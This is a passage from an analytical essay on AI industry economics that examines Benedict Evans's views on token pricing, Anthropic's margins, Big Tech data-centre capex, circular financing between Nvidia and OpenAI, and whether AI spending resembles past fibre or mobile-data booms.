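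Tunguz also reports that frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to the mid-40s, as companies moved to smaller and cheaper models. Part of the 41% may reflect that move, since the average price falls when customers choose cheaper models, even if no lab changes its prices. But OpenAI did cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80%. It also agreed to resell competitors' open-weight models with Baseten, a company that runs models for other businesses, suggesting that it accepts customers will not use its own models for everything.

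A few months of data from one company's customers cannot establish a long-term trend, and Tunguz invests in software start-ups, many of which would benefit from cheap models. The share of tokens also understates the importance of frontier models. If a frontier token costs five times as much as the average for other models, frontier models' 45% of tokens would account for about 80% of spending.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst and former White House adviser, objects that people have been declaring models "good enough" too early ever since GPT-4. This is a serious problem for Evans's first question, because a survey of what people do with today's models cannot include work that no model can do yet. Anyone who decided in 2023 that GPT-4 was good enough would have been right about many of the emails and summaries people asked it for, but would have missed the coding agents that caused the shortage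 of 2026. The pattern may be continuing, since Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #192* that Anthropic's growth picked up again after it released Opus 5.5.

Ball's objection shows that demand for frontier models can last a long time, but not that labs can charge high prices for each model for long. If cheap models reach today's frontier in six months, a lab has six months to earn back its investment before it needs another advance. Evans's thesis would be in doubt if new uses kept appearing at the frontier faster than old ones moved to cheap models, and if the labs also avoided competing away the profit. So far new uses are appearing while old ones move to cheap models, and no one has compared the two rates over a long enough period.

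### Anthropic's accounts

The best evidence against Evans comes from the S-1, the filing required before a public share sale in the United States, that Anthropic submitted in late October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*, discusses it with the investor Evangelos Simoudis, and both call Anthropic's growth exceptional. Revenue for each dollar spent on computing had risen from 40 cents to $2.08. The five largest customers' share of revenue had fallen from 36% to 21%, so the growth did not depend on a few big buyers.

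If the $2.08 counts only spending on inference, it implies a gross margin of about 52%, slightly above the range Evans gives. If it also counts training, Anthropic was taking in about twice what it spent on all its computing, and Evans's remark that training costs far more than revenue would no longer apply to it. Either way, Anthropic's spending on computing had fallen from $2.50 to less than 50 cents per dollar of sales. Commodity suppliers' finances do not usually improve this much while the number of competitors is growing.

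Evans has a reply in his July essay, where he says the only certain things about token prices are that there is a shortage and that the situation is unstable. Sellers can be expected to earn high margins when customers compete for scarce capacity, even if the product is a commodity, as oil producers do in a shortage. The accounts also stop at the end of June, before the release of Kimi K3 and the price falls that Tunguz reports. Simoudis does not think open-weight models have yet had the effect on business customers that he expects. He says many companies are trying smaller closed models first. Lorica still sees reluctance to use Chinese models.

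But scarcity can explain Anthropic's margins only while the shortage lasts. If Anthropic keeps those margins after new data centres have relieved the shortage, Evans will need another explanation, most obviously that customers are willing to pay for a better model. Tunguz's figures suggest that the test of whether margins will last may already have begun. A lab with a 45% margin that cut its prices by 41% without reducing its costs would be left with a margin of about 7%. Anthropic could survive that for some time, since it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, but its survival would be consistent with Evans's view, because he has always said that the labs' advantage is their large cash reserves.

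### Washington and Beijing

All of this assumes that companies remain free to sell and download the models they want. Evans says Donald Trump and China could change that. In July China was reportedly considering regulation of open models, and some people close to Trump had suggested the same. If American businesses lost access to the best open models, the closed labs could charge more without improving their own. Evans mentions that many people see Anthropic's calls for regulation, and sometimes OpenAI's, as an attempt to get rules that favour those companies.

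On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers running restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The next Kimi model might therefore need permission, unlike the last one. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

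The American government has mostly intervened with the closed labs. In June, before Evans's essay, it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government's voluntary arrangement for seeing new models before release had become a licensing system in practice. If anything, that helps open models, because a business that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever happens to the supplier. Evans pointed out in July that the United States had no leading open model after Meta abandoned its Llama series, a gap that Ergo has since partly filled. If Chinese models were banned, American companies would now have a cheap domestic alternative, although Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

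## Data-centre spending and the comparison with past bubbles

If models become cheap and interchangeable, it is unclear what the largest technology companies will gain from their spending on data centres. Evans asks on a slide from May 2026, "What will you get if you win the capex war?" In his February essay, he wondered whether the money bought a competitive advantage or "just a seat at the table".

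### How much the big four are spending

In November 2025 Evans put the big four's capex for that year at about $400 billion. Another slide in the same presentation gave $350 billion, but he has used the higher figure since. The companies then kept raising their spending plans for 2026. The most recent total comes from Fitzgerald (2026), who added up what they told investors in October in *Follow the CAPEX*.

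| Date of figure | Year covered | Big four capex | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2025 | about $400bn | Evans |
| February 2026 | 2026, planned | at least $650bn | Evans |
| May 2026 | 2026, planned | $700bn | Evans |
| October 2026 | 2026, planned | $720–740bn | Fitzgerald |

Evans labels Amazon's part of his chart as AWS, its cloud business, while Fitzgerald includes the whole company. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion.

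The four companies spent more than $210 billion in that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion, but it blamed other companies for delivering capacity late. The guidance Fitzgerald quotes for 2027 includes no numbers. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

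Evans compares these sums with the roughly $300 billion a year that all the world's telecoms companies invest. The big four's plans for 2026 are nearly two and a half times that. In May he added a comparison with the oil and gas industry, which invests about $1 trillion a year. The big four would match that next year if Fitzgerald is right. These comparisons show the scale of the spending, but we can't judge from them whether it is excessive, because a new industry has to build infrastructure that mature industries already have.

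Capex as a share of sales is more informative. Evans charts it for each of the four companies since 2010 and concludes that they used to be "asset-light businesses" that could pay for their investments out of the cash they generated. Alphabet's capex has since reached roughly 41% of sales. It spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, when its revenue was running at about half a trillion dollars a year.

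In December 2025, Evans (2025) wrote that free cash flow, the cash left from a company's operations after capex, had paid for most of the AI spending so far, but that this was changing. Meta had just raised $30 billion in ordinary debt and another $30 billion through a separate entity that kept the borrowing off Meta's balance sheet. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined free cash flow then fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the last quarter of that period.

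Alphabet's free cash flow had turned negative in the spring, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026). It had stopped buying back its shares and was preparing to sell $40 billion of new ones. A European fine and the cost of chips it was building for customers contributed to the autumn shortfall, along with data-centre spending. Evans had written a year earlier that the big four could afford the spending "up to a point", but a company that needs to sell shares to help fund its investments is no longer in that position.

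### Why they keep spending

Evans calls the period since ChatGPT "three years of FOMO" (fear of missing out). The companies see AI as both a huge new market and a threat to everything they already sell, and the models have kept improving as spending has risen. He quotes Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in 2024 that under-investing was a much greater risk than over-investing.

The argument can hold even if the money will probably be wasted. Suppose building too much would cost a company $100 billion, while building too little would carry a 10% chance of losing a business worth $2 trillion. The expected loss from building too little is $200 billion, so the company should spend the $100 billion even though there is a 90% chance it won't need to. High capital spending is therefore poor evidence that executives expect high returns.

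It also means four sensible companies can together build too much, because each is preparing to serve some of the same customers. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach makes a similar point about competitive fear and adds that useful infrastructure can still lose its original investors a lot of money.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has said that in the very worst case, the company would have "pre-built for a couple of years". That reasoning is sound for buildings but less so for servers. Alphabet generally expects its servers to last six years, so two idle years would use up a third of their useful life.

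### Circular revenue

OpenAI wants to spend on the scale of the big four but doesn't have their profits. In September 2025 Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use the money for data centres full of Nvidia's chips. Evans (2025) thought this looked a lot like vendor financing, in which a supplier funds its customers' purchases, as equipment makers often did in the telecoms bubble.

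People began calling the result "circular revenue". Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gets its cash back and reports $10 billion of sales. At a gross margin of 75%, the chips cost about $2.5 billion to make, so Nvidia has in effect exchanged them for $10 billion of OpenAI's shares. The sale is real in the sense that OpenAI has the chips and can earn money with them. But if OpenAI fails, Nvidia loses both the value of its stake and one of its largest customers.

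In October OpenAI agreed to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips from AMD, Nvidia's smaller competitor, and received the right to acquire up to 10% of AMD. Much of Nvidia's cash came from selling chips to the big four, so Evans (2025) suggested, half seriously, that Google and Microsoft were really paying for OpenAI's chips. Nvidia's money was then helping OpenAI build up AMD.

Evans does not regard any of this as irrational. In a November column, he asked what a sensible chief executive would do in Nvidia's or OpenAI's position (Evans, 2025). Nvidia had $77 billion of free cash flow in a year and could not get TSMC to make its chips faster, so it used the money to encourage demand and tie customers to its products. OpenAI had shares that almost every investor wanted but little infrastructure of its own, so it exchanged shares for infrastructure while it could. Evans accepted that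 Nvidia's deals might inflate a bubble further, but asked "what else should they do?"

The Nvidia investment never closed in its original form. In February 2026 Evans (2026) reported that a $30 billion investment had replaced it.

### OpenAI's gigawatts

The industry measures data centres by the electric power they can draw. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had commitments for more than 30 gigawatts, at a cost of $1.4 trillion. It ended the year with 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI also said it hoped eventually to build one gigawatt every week, at $20 billion each. Evans put that at about $1 trillion a year and calculated that OpenAI would be adding the equivalent of two-thirds of the world's existing data-centre capacity annually.

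The multiplication is right, but $20 billion is far below what a gigawatt cost at the time. OpenAI's commitments work out at about $47 billion per gigawatt. In February, Evans (2026) gave a rule of thumb of $30–50 billion, at which a gigawatt a week would cost $1.6–2.6 trillion a year. OpenAI's target therefore depended both on raising the money and on costs falling by a third or more.

That same month OpenAI was reportedly telling investors that it planned to spend $600 billion by 2030. That is less than half of the $1.4 trillion, but the larger figure had no timetable, so OpenAI may have postponed some of the spending rather than given it up. At $30–50 billion per gigawatt, $600 billion would pay for 12 to 20 gigawatts, or less than five months' work at one a week. Evans pointed out that it still came to $120 billion a year. He had earlier repeated an infrastructure investor's word for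 such announcements, "bragawatts", but he also took them seriously as an attempt by Altman to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough suppliers and investors believe OpenAI will be one of the giants, they may give it the means to become one.

### What people mean by a bubble

People who argue about an AI bubble may mean too many data centres, overpriced shares or fragile financing. A company can have any one of these problems without the others, and Evans's remarks cover all three.

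Evans does not think there are too many data centres yet. In July 2026 he wrote that construction was "far behind demand". Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). But the capacity that companies are ordering during this shortage will arrive in later years. Evans has listed several ways this could go wrong: demand might slow, a lot of new capacity might open at once, the models might stop improving with more computing power, or someone might find a way to get the same results with much less.

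Evans separates the quality of a company from the value of its shares. He wrote in November 2025 that AI could work extremely well and change the world, and investors could still be paying too much for it. In bubbles, he says, people draw smooth lines on charts and assume they will continue. He recalls crypto enthusiasts whose charts "proved" that hundreds of billions of people would be using Bitcoin by 2025. People in bubbles also insist that this time is different. Evans agrees that every bubble is different from the last, "but it can still be a bubble".

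In a Bank of America survey of fund managers in October 2025, 54% thought AI shares were in a bubble and 38% did not, according to *is the ai industry in a bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A year later, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day, wiping out about $500 billion of market value, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. The fall shows how much good news investors had already priced in, but it was not only a reaction to AI spending, because slower growth in search was also a reason.

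Evans's worries about financing are more specific. Borrowing magnifies gains when things go well and "tends to unwind painfully when they don't", as he wrote of the Nvidia deal. Microsoft and Alphabet have large profits to fall back on, but Oracle was borrowing against an older, declining business, and some analysts thought its cloud capex might exceed its revenue. OpenAI has no such business at all. In November 2025 its finance chief said it would like a federal loan guarantee, which Evans (2025) thought had not helped. (Altman later said the discussions had been about chip factories, not OpenAI's data centres.)

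Thompson, of Stratechery, worries about this most. He believes in the technology but fears that the money will run out before the returns arrive. In a podcast interview that 龙 summarised in Chinese in *AI热潮的终局，是19世纪铁路泡沫？*, he said that technology companies had used up their free cash flow, then exhausted the debt markets in about a year, and were now turning to shareholders. He compared this with nineteenth-century American railways, which took decades to earn back money their builders had borrowed for much shorter periods. The railways survived the crash, but many of their investors did not do well. Thompson also argued that Nvidia was hiding discounts by guaranteeing some of its customers' borrowing, which keeps its profit margin high but exposes it to a risk that an ordinary price cut would not.

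Evans made his strongest statement in February 2026, when he wrote that the only certain thing about AI was that "if we're not in a bubble now, we will be". He did not say which kind of bubble he meant. In the same column he noted that people had predicted the dotcom crash in 1997 and another technology crash since 2016. He avoided their mistake by giving no date, but that also makes his forecast very hard to prove wrong.

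### A clear bubble, or none

Ed Zitron, a technology writer who publishes long analyses of AI companies' finances, has no such doubts. In an essay written when OpenAI had promised 17 gigawatts, he argued that AI was in a bubble that would "inevitably (and violently) collapse in the near future". He quoted the financial analyst Gil Luria, who said there was not enough capital to build everything OpenAI had promised, but enough to continue "for at least a little while longer". OpenAI had raised its total to 30 gigawatts by the end of October 2025, and building has continued for more than a year since Luria's comment. *The AI Demand Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) calls the demand for AI a bubble too.

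Albergotti (2026), in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown*, is just as confident that money will not be what derails AI. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, has defended the spending more fully. In spring 2026 he predicted that Google's free cash flow would be about zero the following year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Semianalysis CEO* (2026). He meant this as praise, because he considers Google and Amazon the best allocators of capital in history and sees their willingness to give up cash as proof of commitment. Alphabet, Google's parent company, generated $165 billion in cash from its operations in 2025.

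But a good record in search and online retail is weak evidence about a business with such different costs. A company acting on Pichai's reasoning would also spend heavily even if it expected poor returns. Sales are better evidence for Patel's side. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Google's cloud revenue rose 103%, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026).

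These figures do not settle the argument with Zitron, because the labs are very large cloud customers. Evans cited a report in February that Anthropic expected to pay its cloud providers $180 billion for training and inference by 2029. A cloud company's sales grow by the same amount whether a lab pays with investors' money or with revenue from its own customers. Anthropic's filing showed revenue of about twice its spending on computing, which makes this less of a worry in its case and helps to explain why the collapse Zitron expected has not come.

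### The fibre comparison

During the dotcom boom, telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. Many went bankrupt, and others later bought the unused cable cheaply. Evans has two objections to the common comparison between this and AI data centres.

One difference is that companies built fibre well ahead of demand, whereas AI companies cannot build fast enough to meet it. Evans admits that nobody knows whether this will last. With $1 trillion or more of new data centres on the way, the argument applies to 2026 rather than 2029.

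He considers his other objection more important. Most of the cost of fibre was digging the trenches. Once the cable was in the ground, carrying more traffic was cheap, so a company that had built too much had spare capacity for years. With AI, more use requires more chips, and companies can stop buying them if demand is lower than expected.

That is true of chips they have not bought yet, but the ones already in data centres are a sunk cost, like a trench. In the previous section's example, a lab spent $55 to supply $100 of tokens, and $35 of that $55 was depreciation on servers. The owner has already paid the $35, so if the servers would otherwise stand idle, it is better off selling at any price above the remaining $20. In a glut, the price could fall by 80% before it made sense to turn the machines off. Bandwidth prices collapsed after the dotcom boom for the same reason.

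Companies also cannot always stop buying. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, as well as $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Unless it can get out of those contracts, much of its future spending is closer to a fixed cost than Evans's distinction implies.

Chips also age much faster than cable. Telecoms companies expected fibre to last 20 to 30 years, but about two-thirds of the capex discussed in *What I Learned about Hyperscalers’ AI Spend* (2026) loses its value over three to five years. Alphabet's estimate is six years. The shorter lifespan would make a glut shorter, because old chips become uneconomic and companies can wait before replacing them. But buyers would have only a few years to earn their money back, and there would be less for anyone else to pick up cheaply after a crash. The buildings and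 power supplies would last longer, and Thompson thinks spare electricity would be the most useful thing left behind.

Evans is right that a data-centre glut would probably not last as long as the fibre glut did. But his objection gives investors much less reassurance about prices during the glut.

### Mobile data

Evans prefers his comparison with mobile data, where operators do have to buy more equipment as traffic grows. About 15 years ago, smartphones overwhelmed mobile networks, and operators scrambled to add capacity and change their prices. Customers didn't know how many megabytes a video or a map would use, so the operators eventually settled on monthly bundles with a data limit. He expects token pricing to need something similar.

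Mobile traffic grew by several orders of magnitude over 20 years. The industry now has annual revenue of $1 trillion and capex of $200 billion, but its shares "have gone nowhere".

The comparison with mobile is gloomier than it first appears, because it does not depend on a crash. Fibre investors lost their money when demand failed to arrive in time, whereas mobile operators' shareholders gained little even though demand did arrive. Evans's argument about models could therefore be right even if there is no AI bubble.

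The comparison makes the operators look slightly worse than they were, because share prices leave out dividends, and telecoms companies tend to pay large ones. Unlike mobile operators, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft also own many of the products that will use the tokens, so they can lose money on the infrastructure and make it back in advertising, shopping or office software. OpenAI and Anthropic are much more exposed. However, the mobile industry spends only 20% of its revenue on capex, about half of Alphabet's recent share. If AI infrastructure ended up with a mobile operator's profits, today's level of spending would be very hard to sustain.

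Evans does not claim that AI will follow the same path. He writes that you can't prove something will turn out like mobile by showing how much it resembles mobile. He remembers clever people in the technology industry insisting that Android would beat the iPhone because it was open, just as Windows PCs had beaten the closed Mac. He thinks "doomers" make the same mistake when they say AI is like nuclear weapons. His warning applies to anyone who relies on the resemblance alone, but not to someone who explains how a particular AI system could cause a disaster.

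The warning applies equally to Evans's own comparison of AI with mobile data. Mobile data disproves the idea that a technology this important must make its owners rich, because one counterexample is enough, but it doesn't show how likely AI is to become another.
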